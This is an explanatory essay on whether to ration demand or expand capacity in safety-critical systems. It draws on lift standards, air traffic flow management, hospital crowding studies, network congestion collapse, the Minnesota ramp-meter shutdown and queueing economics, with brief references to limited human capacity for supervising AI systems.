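# Rationing Demand or Expanding Capacity: How to Keep Safety-Critical Systems Within Safe Limits

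## Demand, capacity and safe limits

Air traffic control, power grids, hospitals, dams and emergency telephone lines can each handle only so much at once, and people may die when they are overloaded. As use approaches that limit, the people in charge can restrict it or expand the system's capacity. Restrictions deny or delay service for as long as they last. Expansion takes money and time, and it doesn't relieve the system until the work is done. The same choice now arises with powerful AI systems, where the people responsible must decide how much use to allow while their means of supervising it are still limited.

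A passenger lift is the simplest case. A plate in the car gives the rated load, say 1,275 kg or 17 persons, at 75 kg each. If 20 people want to ride, someone can keep three of them out, or the owner can install a stronger cable and car and put up a new plate. The lift industry has done both. According to *Rated Load and Maximum Available Car Area* (2022), attendants in the United States of the 1920s pushed so many passengers into large cars that people began to worry about overloading. The response was to require stronger lifts. Designers had allowed for 60 pounds on each square foot of car floor; the American safety code raised this to 100 pounds in 1925 for lifts carrying 10,000 pounds, and to 127.5 pounds in 1937. Modern standards also limit the number of people who can fit, so no attendant has to turn them away. Elevator World's *Applying ISO 8100-32:2020 to Rated Load and Available Car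 Area* explains that larger cars are deliberately given less floor per passenger so that a crowd cannot overload them. A car for 6 persons may have at most 1.30 square metres of floor, about 0.22 for each person, while a car for 33 may have at most 5.00, about 0.15 each.

### The basic terms

*Demand* is what users would ask of a system if nothing held them back. *Capacity* is the most load the system can handle in a given time with its present equipment, staff and procedures. The *safe limit* is the load above which those in charge judge the risk of serious harm unacceptable. Suppose that airlines would like to send 120 flights an hour through a stretch of airspace, that its controllers could handle at most 110, and that their managers consider anything above 100 too dangerous. Demand is then 120 flights an hour, capacity is 110, and the safe limit is 100.

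*Load* is the part of demand that managers admit, and *margin* is the distance between the load and the safe limit. If demand is 120 flights an hour, the safe limit is 100 and managers admit 95, the load is 95 and the margin is 5. The other 25 flights have to wait, take another route or stay on the ground. Admitting less than the full demand is *rationing*, whether by a cap, a priority rule, a price, a lottery or a delay.

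The size of the excess depends on whether it is measured from capacity or from the safe limit. Demand of 120 flights is 10 above capacity but 20 above the safe limit. If a manager adds capacity for ten more flights and then admits all 120, the airspace will be full, with no safety margin.

Load is easy to count by watching the system, but demand is harder to measure. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* separates three kinds of traffic data that EUROCONTROL, the European body that coordinates air traffic, keeps for its simulations. "Initial demand" comes from the latest flight plans, "regulated demand" comes from the plans as changed by flow restrictions, and "actual demand" comes from position reports of aircraft in flight. This "actual demand" is really load. Even initial demand leaves out flights that airlines never planned because they expected delays.

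In air traffic management, "capacity" is itself a safe limit. EUROCONTROL defines the capacity of a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or a small team looks after, as the number of flights controllers can handle in a specified time "without infringing safety or causing overload".

### Why the safe limit lies below full capacity

Not every overfull system needs a safe limit, since crowding may only be unpleasant, as in a museum, but an overloaded emergency line can kill people. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight gives the customary definition, under which a system is safety-critical if a breakdown could put people's lives at risk, cost a great deal of money or badly harm the environment. He includes medical care, aircraft and nuclear power, but also electricity supply, water management and the American 911 emergency service, since a long loss of 911 would certainly injure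 or kill people.

One of Knight's cases is the London ambulance service, which on 26 October 1992 switched from manual to computer-aided dispatch across its whole area at once. The new system worked at first, but as demand rose during the day, a complex sequence of events left it practically out of action. Ambulances went out so late that Knight sees good reason to think people died or were harmed. Demand was not the only cause, because the software was new and the service had changed everything in one step. But the system's early success under light load was a poor test of whether it could handle heavier demand.

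The simplest reason to keep average load below capacity is that load varies. If controllers can handle at most 110 flights an hour and traffic varies by ten either side of its average, an average of 100 keeps the busiest hours just within the limit. An average of 105 would bring 115 flights in the busiest hours, five more than the controllers can handle.

Equipment failures also reduce capacity. If the capacity of 110 comes from eleven desks handling ten flights each, a broken radio at one desk reduces it to 100. That is still enough for a load of 100, but only if the hour is no busier than average. A limit of 100 therefore protects against a busy hour or a broken radio, but not both at once.

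People also need spare time, because they make mistakes that they must notice and correct, and because a fault gives them more to do. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe a space shuttle launch in which a ground controller noticed, several minutes into the ascent, that a power unit was losing hydraulic fluid. His team had to work out at once whether the leak was bad enough to abort (it was not). They then had to inform the flight director and the other teams, plan a different order for shutting down the power units to learn more about the leak, and get the change to the astronauts. Engineers came with questions, meetings followed, and mission control brought in extra staff. The leak multiplied the work of people who were already busy, and a team with no time to spare would have had to drop something. In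 *Colliding Dilemmas*, which deals with a hospital, Stephens, Woods and colleagues call this kind of reserve a "margin of maneuver", a cushion of possible actions and extra resources that keeps a system working when something unexpected happens.

How large should the gap between capacity and safe limit be? For lift ropes there is a formula. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* gives the factor of safety as

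f = S × N / W

where S is the breaking strength of one rope, N the number of lengths of rope under load, and W the greatest static weight on the ropes, with the car and its full rated load counted in. In one table of minimum factors, the California Department of Industrial Relations requires 7.60 at a rope speed of 50 feet a minute and 8.10 at 125 feet a minute. Ropes that just meet the lower figure would, on paper, carry 7.6 times the heaviest weight the rules let anyone hang on them. The required factor rises with speed, presumably in part because W leaves out the pull of starting and stopping. The lift as a whole has far less in reserve than its ropes. ISO (2004), the international standards body, lists among the basic assumptions behind lift standards that safe operation is assured up to 125% of the rated load, or about 1,594 kg for the 17-person car.

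The limit for air traffic controllers comes from simulation and judgement, because people cannot be tested to failure. EUROCONTROL's simulator adds up the minutes that controllers spend on separate tasks such as radio calls, searching for conflicts between flight paths and coordinating with neighbouring sectors. According to Russo, a sector is full when these tasks take 70% of the working time, or 42 minutes in an hour. The other 30% is for recuperation and for work that the simulator cannot count as separate events, such as a general watch on the radar screen, so not all of it is spare capacity. EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% in its first studies by adjusting the model alongside real-time simulations. Other authorities may use different thresholds. At a workshop of ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, an anonymous participant put the threshold at 60% in Brazil and Saudi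 Arabia and at 90% in the United States. This is weak evidence, and the agencies may not be counting the same tasks, but if the figures are roughly right, the safe limit depends a good deal on who sets it.

### Four responses to excess demand

SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025) sets out the principle that when forecast traffic exceeds a sector's capacity, managers either open another sector or restrict traffic. Opening a sector adds capacity by dividing the airspace between more controllers. Restricting traffic is rationing, and aviation has a standing service for it called air traffic flow management. Under the ICAO definition reproduced in SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, the service's purpose includes keeping the volume of traffic "compatible with the capacities declared by the appropriate ATS [air traffic services] authority". A main reason to cap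 a sector's traffic, according to *Human machine collaboration in en route operations*, is to protect controllers from overload and the fatigue and errors that come with it.

Operators can also accept more risk or let the service get slower or worse, though these options are less likely to appear in a manual.

Accepting more risk means letting the load rise past the safe limit, from 100 flights to 110 in the invented airspace. A manager can do this without announcing it, by declaring a higher limit while the staff, equipment and procedures stay the same. On paper, this looks like new capacity. SKYbrary's *Capacity Management* warns of a "natural drive to extend capacity" so as to restrict fewer aircraft, and says that the extension should not make flying less safe. Most days at 110 would probably pass without an accident, which makes it hard for people inside the organisation to argue against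 the higher limit. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Breaking Logjams in Knowledge Work* links work overload to the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and to collisions of US Navy ships. Such accidents have several causes, and the link does not establish how much overload contributed.

Letting the service get worse leaves the load unchanged, but users wait longer or get lower quality. If the airspace takes 100 flights an hour and 120 turn up, the queue grows by 20 an hour. After three hours 60 flights are waiting, and the last of them will wait 36 minutes. Longer queues may be tolerable at an airport terminal, and the industry's definition of capacity allows for them. ACI EUROPE, the association of European airports, defines an airport's capacity as the demand it can process while delivering the desired level of service, which it measures partly in queue times. The same building can therefore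 handle more passengers if they put up with longer queues. An ambulance service cannot accept longer waits in the same way, because the wait itself harms patients.

Rationing by delay and an unmanaged queue both make people wait, but with rationing somebody has decided who waits and where. For example, a flow manager can hold a flight at the gate, where it waits safely, instead of letting it arrive unannounced and circle above a full airport, burning fuel and adding to the controllers' work.

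If managers do nothing, they accept two of the four options by default, more risk and worse service. Suppose the managers of the invented airspace make no decision and 120 flights an hour arrive. The controllers will take on as many as they can, which is 110, or ten above the safe limit. The other ten flights each hour will queue, so delays will keep growing.

### Equipment, people and those who decide

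Capacity can be physical, as with runways, power lines and hospital beds, or human, as with controllers, nurses and the reviewers who check a computer system's output. Whichever runs out first sets the limit. A ward with 30 beds and enough nurses for 24 patients has a capacity of 24, and adding ten beds would not change that. In air traffic control, controllers are usually the scarce resource, and EUROCONTROL describes their workload as a fundamental constraint on raising capacity.

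Human capacity also varies more than a runway's. Slides from an ICAO event list factors that affect it, including experience, age, fatigue by day and by night, language proficiency, relations between staff and management, and how many hours in a row a team can sustain the pace. They also list the capacity of the neighbouring unit, since a controller who hands over an aircraft needs a colleague who is free to take it. A capacity figure that is accurate for one hour with a rested team may be too high for the third hour of a night shift.

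The power to choose a response is also divided between operators and regulators. An operator runs a particular system and can limit the load on it, hire staff or buy equipment. A regulator can set rules that bind every operator. California's rope factors apply to every lift they cover, even if the building's owner objects to the expense. In aviation, Annex 11 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires flow management wherever demand at times exceeds declared capacity or is expected to, as quoted in the *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit* (2026) from CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers. ICAO's *Outcomes from ATFM & A-CDM/SG/16* (2026) describes a stricter proposal that would require states to provide flow management for all controlled airspace and designated aerodromes, and to formally determine and declare their capacity. The proposal was still out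 for consultation in April 2026, with application planned for 2030.

A regulator can also limit how far operators let service worsen. The European Union has set targets for air traffic delay that fall from 0.9 minutes per flight in 2025 to 0.5 in 2028 and 2029, as ICAO slides show, and national authorities monitor them. An operator under such a target cannot ration by delay without limit and eventually has to find more capacity. Where no common rule exists, an operator that turns users away may only send them to a competitor with a laxer limit, so it loses the business and the danger moves elsewhere.

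According to CANSO, effective air traffic flow managers give priority wherever possible to measures that increase the available capacity or make better use of it, rather than to limiting demand. That is sensible in a mature industry that can often open another sector when traffic builds up. It is much less obviously right where new capacity takes years to build, or where nobody yet knows how to build it. Under what conditions should those in charge limit demand rather than build capacity? And do those conditions hold for powerful AI systems, where the scarce capacity is the ability of people and their tools to test the systems, monitor them and respond when something goes wrong?

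## How risk rises as a system fills up

Whether to limit demand depends first on what happens as load approaches the safe limit. In most systems, each extra user adds much more delay and danger near the limit than at lower loads, so managers can't trade service against risk at a constant rate. In some systems, admitting more users reduces the total number served.

### Why waiting times grow faster than load

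The simplest model of a queue has one server, such as a single call taker on an emergency line. Calls come in at random moments, vary randomly in length (strictly, they follow an exponential distribution), and wait their turn. Let u be the *utilisation*, which is load divided by capacity. The average wait, measured in average service times, is

W = u / (1 − u)

If a call takes three minutes on average, the call taker can handle 20 an hour, and the formula gives these waits:

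| Calls an hour | Utilisation | Average wait in service times | Average wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 80% | 4 | 12 |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 27 |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 57 |

When calls rise from 16 an hour to 19, the load grows by less than a fifth, but the wait becomes almost five times as long.

If time is measured in average service times, and L is the average number of callers in the system, including the one on the line, then a new caller has to wait for all of them to be served, so the average wait W equals L. (With this kind of variation in length, the call in progress has on average one full service time left, however long it has already lasted.) L also equals the arrival rate, u per service time, multiplied by the average time each caller spends in the system, which is the wait plus one service time. So W = u(W + 1), and solving for W gives the formula u /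 (1 − u). The denominator is the spare capacity. Cutting it from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the wait, though the load rises only from 90% to 95%.

Jacobson and Karels (1988) apply the same theory to computer networks in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. They give the total delay (waiting plus service) as proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is utilisation, and note that the variation in delay grows just as fast. The time needed to clear a backlog grows faster, as 1/(1 − u)². Compared with a queue at 80% utilisation, one at 90% takes about four times as long to clear, and one at 95% about sixteen times as long.

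The formula leaves out several factors that affect waiting times. Most services have more than one server, and sharing a queue shortens the wait. With ten call takers at 90% utilisation, the average wait is about two minutes instead of 27. Regular arrivals also help. If calls came exactly three minutes apart and each lasted exactly three minutes, nobody would wait even at 100% utilisation. Bunched arrivals make waits longer. The formula also describes a long-run average, so it overstates the wait during a rush that ends after an hour, and it doesn't apply to loads above capacity, where the queue keeps growing.

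People also change their behaviour under load. Call takers hurry or get tired, and callers hang up or dial again. Whether a wait causes harm depends on what happens in the meantime. A long queue of AI outputs awaiting human review is dangerous only if someone acts on them before the review. The formula is best taken as a warning about the shape of the curve, and the figures for any real system have to be measured.

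### Crowding and deaths in hospitals

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, measured how hospital deaths vary with occupancy, using German discharge records from 2004 and 2005. They chose patients with any of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, bleeding in the digestive tract, hip replacement after a fracture, pneumonia and stroke. They followed 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 hospitals for up to seven days after the day of admission.

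Kuntz and colleagues found no clear link between occupancy and deaths until a department was 92.5% full. Above that level, mortality rose steeply. About 17% of the patients (14,321 people) experienced occupancy above 92.5%, and 541 of them died. They estimate that 78 of these deaths would not have happened if occupancy had never passed that level. That is one in seven deaths among the exposed patients and one in 55 of all deaths in the sample.

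Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold by arguing that hospitals have several reserves and use them up at about the same time. Planners usually aim for an average occupancy of 85% to 90%, which leaves some beds free for busy days. Managers can call in agency nurses, pay for overtime or cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses work harder and prioritize the sickest patients. While these reserves last, a department can get much busier without more patients dying. Once they run out, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients. They also make more mistakes, because stress raises cortisol, a hormone that impairs memory and attention. This explanation is plausible and fits what Stephens, Woods and colleagues call a margin of maneuver. But Kuntz and colleagues had no daily data on staffing, cortisol or errors, so their figures support the threshold much more directly than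 the explanation.

How did they find the threshold? For each patient and each day, they took x, the highest midnight occupancy that the patient had experienced so far, and estimated the risk of dying that day with a model that included the term

b₁x + b₂ max(x − c, 0)

This line bends at c, with slope b₁ below c and b₁ + b₂ above it. The value of c was estimated from the deaths rather than chosen in advance. The best fit was 92.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 96.0%, and the bent line fitted significantly better than a straight one. The model uses the peak occupancy so far because a mistake made on a crowded day can kill someone on a later, quieter day.

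The main problem with such a comparison is that crowding changes which patients are in the hospital. When beds run short, doctors send the healthier patients home early, so those who remain are sicker and more of them die, even if crowding does no harm. In their main analysis, Kuntz and colleagues therefore counted discharged patients as having survived the week, which can only make crowding look less deadly. In a second analysis, they modelled discharge and death together, using factors that affect when patients go home but probably not whether they die, such as hospitals discharging few people on Sundays, and found a tipping point of 92.4%. They also compared each department with itself over time and adjusted for age, other illnesses, month and day of the week.

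The corrections deal with which patients leave a crowded department, but the patients who enter one may also be sicker in ways that discharge records don't show. The flat part of the curve is also less certain than the bend. When Kuntz and colleagues followed patients for 14 days instead of seven, the tipping point hardly moved (to 92.1%), but deaths rose slightly with occupancy even below it.

The 92.5% figure is also measured against each department's busiest night, not against its staffed beds, as a hospital manager might assume. Kuntz and colleagues had no reliable count of staffed beds, so they divided each night's number of patients by the department's highest number in the period. A department that had 40 patients on its busiest night counts as 92.5% full with 37, whether it has 38 beds or 50.

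If the bend is real, the number of very crowded days matters more than average occupancy. Only 4% of sampled days were above the tipping point. Sharing capacity among hospitals within about 30 kilometres of one another would even out the peaks without changing average occupancy across the group. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that this would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths, before counting any harm from moving patients. For the same reason, extra beds staffed only on the most crowded days would save as many lives as permanently staffed ones, at an estimated 43% lower cost.

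### Do smaller hospitals reach their limit earlier?

In *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in a year of data on 1,152,506 inpatient cases at 102 Swiss general hospitals. They found that each additional day of high occupancy raised a patient's odds of dying within 14 days by about 2% (95% confidence interval 1% to 3%). Unlike earlier researchers, they adjusted for the way crowding on one day changes the next day's mix of admissions and discharges, which in turn affects both crowding and deaths.

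According to Niggli in the University of Basel's announcement, *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, smaller hospitals reach their capacity limit much earlier, and the thresholds for individual hospitals range from 42.1% to 95.9%.

These thresholds are much weaker evidence than they seem. Sharma and colleagues called a day "high" if it was among the busiest 15% or so of that hospital's own year, and did not look for the point at which deaths began to rise in each hospital. A hospital that is usually half empty will therefore get a low threshold, whatever happens to its patients. Average occupancy was 57.8% in the smallest class of hospital and 87.7% in university hospitals, according to Sharma (2021), in *INVEstigating Safety Tipping points in Swiss hospitals*, so the thresholds were bound to differ widely. Sharma and colleagues tried cut-offs from the 75th to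 the 95th percentile and report that the 85th fitted best. But they applied each cut-off to all the hospitals at once, which cannot show that a particular small hospital becomes dangerous at 42%.

Queueing theory gives a better reason to think that small hospitals have to stop admitting patients at a lower occupancy. Random variation is proportionally smaller in a large group. If patients arrive independently of one another, a unit that averages 10 patients will typically vary by about three (30%) in either direction, while one that averages 1,000 will vary by about 32 (3%). The small unit therefore needs to keep a larger share of its beds free to have the same risk of running out. Swiss hospitals do vary in this way. In the smallest class, daily occupancy ranged from 1.7% to 100% within a single year, according to *Variation of Daily Care Demand in Swiss General Hospitals*.

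The Swiss data support the German finding that crowding raises mortality, in another country and with a different method. They provide little evidence about whether there is a tipping point, because a model that sorts days only into "high" and "low" cannot distinguish a sudden bend from a steady rise. The size of the effect is also hard to compare, since the Swiss data cover all inpatients and whole hospitals, while the German data cover very sick patients and single departments. Sharma and colleagues are mistaken in suggesting that the German effect looks too large because it is based on occupancy at admission, since Kuntz and colleagues updated each patient's exposure every day. A manager could reasonably conclude that very full wards increase deaths, but that other hospitals should not copy the 92.5% figure into their rules.

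### Systems that do less when overloaded

A hospital ward at 97% occupancy is more dangerous than one at 90%, but it still treats more patients. Other systems, such as early computer networks, get less done as load rises past a certain point.

In October 1986 the internet suffered the first of a series of breakdowns known as congestion collapses. The data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which were 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits a second to 40, even though the cables were intact and the machines were running. Jacobson and Karels traced much of the trouble to the way computers retransmitted lost data.

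A computer sends data over the network in small packets, and the receiver confirms each one. If no confirmation comes back in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. As the network fills up, confirmations take longer, and senders start to resend packets that are merely late. According to Jacobson and Karels, the timer setting suggested in the protocol's specification could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that, needless copies added to the load and delayed more packets, which led to more copies. Much of the traffic on the busy network then consisted of duplicates.

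A small equation describes the change from a full network to a collapsing one. If N is the new traffic in each short interval and γ is the share of the previous queue that carries over, including the repeats it causes, then the queue in interval i is

Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁

With N = 100 and γ = 0.5, the queue settles at 200 packets. With γ = 1.1, it grows by more than 10% in every interval and stabilizes only if senders cut back at least as quickly as it grows.

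The remedy was to make each sender ration its own traffic. In the version that Jacobson and Karels put into the widely used Berkeley Unix software, a computer starts by sending one packet. It may then have two on the way at once, then four, then eight, as long as confirmations keep coming back. If a confirmation fails to arrive, the computer starts again from one packet and doubles only until it reaches half its previous limit. After that it adds about one packet per round trip. Jacobson and Karels also made the timer allow for variation in delay, and made senders wait longer after each failed attempt. The cuts are large and the increases small because, as they put it, it is easy to saturate a network and hard for the network to recover.

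These changes let the same cables carry more useful data, without any added capacity, because computers sent less into them at once. Brakmo and Peterson later proposed, in 1994, treating a rise in delay as a sign of congestion so that senders could slow down before the network lost any packets, according to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*.

### Failures that outlast their cause

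Repeated requests can also keep a system down after the original problem is gone. Bronson and colleagues (2021) called this a *metastable failure*. As *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarizes their work, a trigger, such as a spike in load or a loss of capacity, pushes the system into a bad state, and a sustaining effect keeps it there.

Suppose a server can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief fault slows it down, so users' programs time out and send each request a second time, doubling the load to 560 a second. The load stays at 560 after the fault ends, because the server is still too slow to answer in time and the programs keep repeating their requests. While this continues, the server can keep up only if the original requests fall below 150 a second. Whether a server can handle its normal load can therefore depend on whether a recent fault has overloaded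 it.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulation of this kind in which the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load fell, while useful work stayed near zero. Metastable failures are rare, but they make up a surprising share of large failures. Huang and colleagues (2022) classed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as metastable. They also collected 22 cases from 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and IBM, and found that repeated requests played a part in more than half.

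More capacity would make the trigger less likely to overload the server. Once the loop has started, operators usually need to turn requests away until the backlog is gone, much as grid operators disconnect some customers to save the rest of the network. But this may not always fix the underlying cause. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), the usual definition of these failures describes symptoms, and the cause is a fault in the system's structure that takes over when poor scheduling favours it over the interactions that would restore stability. On this view, changing the order in which a server does its work could prevent some failures without lowering the limit or enlarging the server.

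People can create the same loop. If callers to an emergency line get no answer and dial again, the line has to handle more calls than there are emergencies.

### The Minnesota ramp-meter experiment

Governments have rarely removed rationing across a whole city as a test, but Minnesota did so with its ramp meters, which are traffic lights at freeway entrances that let cars on a few at a time. By 2000 the Minnesota Department of Transportation had about 430 of them, covering some 210 miles of freeway around Minneapolis and St Paul. Drivers disliked waiting and some doubted that the meters worked, so the state legislature ordered the department to turn them off and measure the effect.

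Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared data from four stretches of freeway with the ramp meters on and off. The evaluators collected data with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October 2000. The department then switched off every meter from 16 October to 8 December. The evaluators ignored the first week so that drivers could adjust, then collected five more weeks of data.

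Without the meters, traffic volume on the freeways fell by 9%, and peak throughput, measured in vehicle miles, fell by 14%. Average freeway travel time in the rush period rose by 22% and became almost twice as unpredictable. The freeways that normally had meters had 476 crashes during rush periods, compared with 261 before. Crashes normally increase as the days get shorter and the weather worsens, but 476 was still 26% more than the 377 that Cambridge Systematics calculated would have been normal, based on earlier years.

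A meter raises throughput partly by breaking up groups of cars that would otherwise force their way in together. Traffic on the main road then brakes less and keeps moving, so each lane carries more people. The pattern of crashes during the shutdown fits this explanation. Sideswipes tripled, while rear-end collisions rose by 15%.

The average driver gained little time from the meters, however. On a typical nine-mile stretch, drivers saved 2.5 minutes on the freeway but waited 2.3 minutes on the ramp. Those with longer journeys gained more, and only 54% of rush-period travellers routinely met a working meter. Cambridge Systematics estimated the benefits at $40 million a year, after subtracting $8 million for the extra fuel drivers burned with the meters on. Most of the value came from more predictable journeys, worth $25 million, and fewer crashes, worth $18 million. Lower emissions added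 $4 million, and shorter average journey times only $247,000.

The shutdown has weaknesses as an experiment. No comparable city kept its meters on as a control, and the "before" period was always in early autumn and the "after" period in late autumn. The evaluators attributed 116 of the 215 extra crashes to the season, so an unusually bad November could have changed the result a great deal. Levinson and Sheikh (2002), in *Traffic Equilibration*, expected weekly changes in traffic volume to shrink as drivers adjusted, but the changes kept growing as the shutdown went on, so the long-run effect might have been larger or smaller than the one measured.

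Cambridge Systematics reviewed eight other evaluations, in which meters also reduced crashes, by 32% on average. The comparable figure for Minnesota is about 21%, the drop from 476 crashes without meters to 377 with them. After the test, the department turned the meters back on, but with shorter hours and faster green lights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) summarises a follow-up on four corridors, where freeway travel times were 5% to 10% longer in 2001 than in 2000. Looser rationing may be the reason, though a year's growth in traffic could also have caused the delay.

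### When rationing serves more people

Rationing can therefore affect the amount of service in two different ways. Overload reduced output on the freeways, and reduced it much more on the internet of 1986. Holding some users back for a while let more of them through in total. When such a system is near the point of collapse, the same limit improves both safety and service, so its manager does not have to choose between them.

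In a hospital, crowding raises the risk to patients without reducing the number treated, at least over the range that Kuntz and colleagues studied. Turning a patient away protects those already in the ward but may harm the person refused. Suppose, using invented figures, that one more admission to a ward of 30 raises each patient's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.03 expected deaths across the ward. If a woman with a heart attack would face an extra ten percentage points of risk by going elsewhere, turning her away adds 0.10 expected deaths, so the ward should admit her. If postponing a man's planned operation raises his risk by half a point, the delay adds only 0.005 expected deaths, so the ward should postpone it. Every hospital has to make this comparison, which explains why hospitals cancel planned operations before they refuse emergencies.

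A single system can behave in both ways at different loads. A network at 60% of capacity is only slower than one at 30%, and limiting traffic there would deny people service for a small gain in speed. Rationing also leaves some people worse off even when it increases total output. In the Minnesota surveys, people who lived furthest from the centre were the most likely to think traffic had got worse without the meters, while drivers on one of the four corridors tended to believe their trips had become shorter.

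Where a limit is set matters as much as having one. Holding cars back from a freeway can get more of them home when it is crowded, but only makes them late when it is empty. Many of the Minnesota drivers seem to have noticed the difference. After the shutdown, they appreciated the meters more but were also more inclined to complain that the department used them when traffic was flowing freely. About 70% wanted the department to keep the meters but change how they worked.

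## Ways of rationing demand and what they cost

A ramp meter releases cars in the order they arrive, so a surgeon driving to an emergency waits behind someone going to buy paint. Anyone who limits the load on a system must also decide whom to turn away, and every way of deciding has drawbacks.

### Why users left alone overfill a shared system

Demand needs limiting because people sometimes use a system even when their presence does more harm than good. Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969) explains why. In his model, users arrive at random at a single server, look at the queue and decide whether to join. A user joins if the service is worth more to him than his own expected wait. He has no reason to consider the delay he causes for those who join behind him.

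Suppose service times and the gaps between arrivals both average six minutes. Each user values the service at $12 and six minutes of his time at $1. A user who finds eleven people ahead of him expects to spend twelve service times in the system, which costs him $12, so he is just willing to join. The number of people in the system can therefore reach twelve.

Is that too many? Let k be the most people allowed in at once. When arrivals and service are equally fast, every number of people from 0 to k is equally likely. The average number present is then k/2, and a share 1/(k + 1) of users find the system full and leave. The total benefit to users in each six minutes, after subtracting their time, is

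12 × k/(k + 1) − k/2

This is $5.08 when k is 12 and $7.60 when k is 4, the best limit. The stricter limit turns away 20% of users instead of 8% but makes users as a whole about 50% better off.

A toll of $7.50 would have the same effect, because a user who found four people ahead of him would have to spend $12.50 in money and time on a service worth $12. Naor also found that an operator who maximizes revenue will tend to charge too much. In this example the operator would charge $9, and the system would never hold more than three people.

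Hassin showed in 1985 that users would limit their own numbers correctly if the server always took the newest arrival first, since the person at the back would then bear all the delay. That rule is unsuitable for an ambulance service, but the result confirms that overcrowding comes from the delay joiners impose on others. Naor's model leaves out two safety effects. Extra users may cause accidents as well as delay, which strengthens the case for a limit. The case is weaker if those who leave do something more dangerous instead, as they may.

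### Deciding whom to turn away

Managers of crowded airports usually cap total flights and give each airline a share of the slots, normally based on past use. New York's LaGuardia and JFK and Washington's Reagan National have strict slots, according to The Points Guy's *1 in 3 SFO flights arrived late in June*. The manager needs to know only the safe limit and each airline's record, not what any particular flight is worth. As a result, a half-empty plane may keep its slot while an airline with 200 waiting passengers has none. Newcomers and growing airlines lose most. If airlines forfeit the slots they don't use, they can fly nearly empty planes to keep them.

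Hospitals give priority by need because it turns away the people who can most safely wait. But somebody has to judge need, and the people who know most about it often have a reason to exaggerate. Until March 2002, American transplant centres could move a patient up the waiting list for a liver by placing him in intensive care. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) reports that after the rule changed, the use of intensive care fell most sharply in areas with several competing centres, though the patients who received livers there were no less sick than before. Lists of approved users for restricted AI models also give some users priority, and they depend on similar judgements.

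Charging a price turns away the users least willing to pay. The manager doesn't have to know who needs the service, but she has to guess how users will respond to set a price that meets the target load. Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of need when some users are much richer than others. Users can avoid a price by moving into an exempt category. London exempted minicabs when it began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2003, and ended the exemption in 2019 after the number of minicabs had grown several-fold, presumably in large part because of ride-hailing apps.

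A lottery requires only a list of those eligible. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, held one in December 2000 to allot a reduced number of flights at LaGuardia. A lottery is fair among people with equal claims, but the most urgent case may lose. People can also game it by entering more than once. In the US lottery for skilled-worker visas, more than half of the roughly 759,000 eligible entries for the 2024 fiscal year were for people entered more than once. The government then began to draw people instead of entries, and the number of eligible entries fell to about 470,000 the following year.

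Enforced delay requires the least information, because the manager only has to know how fast the system can safely take users. In spring 2026 the FAA restricted side-by-side landings at San Francisco, which cut the number of planes that could land each hour. The Points Guy reports that by June one flight in three was arriving at least 15 minutes late. Under enforced delay, people who cannot wait give up the service, even if they need it most. Delay is also more wasteful than a toll, because the operator can spend toll revenue on something useful, while the hours users spend waiting are lost.

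Enforced delay once gave airlines a reason to withhold information about late and cancelled flights. When too many flights were heading for one airport, the FAA assigned landing times partly using the airlines' latest estimates. An airline that reported a late plane could be given an even later landing time, and one that reported a cancellation could lose its landing time. Many airlines therefore didn't report these changes, and landing times went to waste. In the late 1990s the FAA began to assign landing times by the original schedule and to let airlines reuse those of their own cancelled flights, so reporting a delay or cancellation no longer put them at a disadvantage.

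### A price or a cap?

If managers knew exactly what each flight was worth, they could set a price that produced the same load as any cap. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares prices and caps when managers have to choose before they know what it will cost users to cut back. A cap fixes the load but leaves that cost uncertain, while a price leaves the load uncertain because users cut back only until giving up one more flight would cost them more than the price.

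Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of a price over a cap is

Δ = s/(2C²) × (B + C)

Here C is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each further cancelled flight costs the airlines than the one before. B is the slope of marginal benefit, or how much the safety gain changes with each further cancellation. B is negative because the first flights removed from a crowded airspace improve safety the most. The variance s measures how uncertain managers are about marginal cost.

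If the marginal cost of cancelling flights is θ higher than expected, airlines that face a price will cancel θ/C fewer flights. They cancel more when cancelling is cheap and fewer when it is expensive, which saves them s/(2C) on average. But the load now varies, and the extra harm in crowded hours exceeds the harm avoided in quiet ones. The net harm averages −Bs/(2C²), which is positive because B is negative. Subtracting it from the saving gives the formula.

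In the invented airspace described earlier, demand is 120 flights an hour and the safe limit is 100. Managers expect the twentieth cancellation to cost the airlines $2,000 and to bring a safety benefit worth $2,000. Each further cancellation costs $100 more than the last, so C is 100, and brings $400 less benefit, so B is −400. The airlines' marginal cost is equally likely to turn out $1,000 higher or $1,000 lower than expected, so s is 1,000,000.

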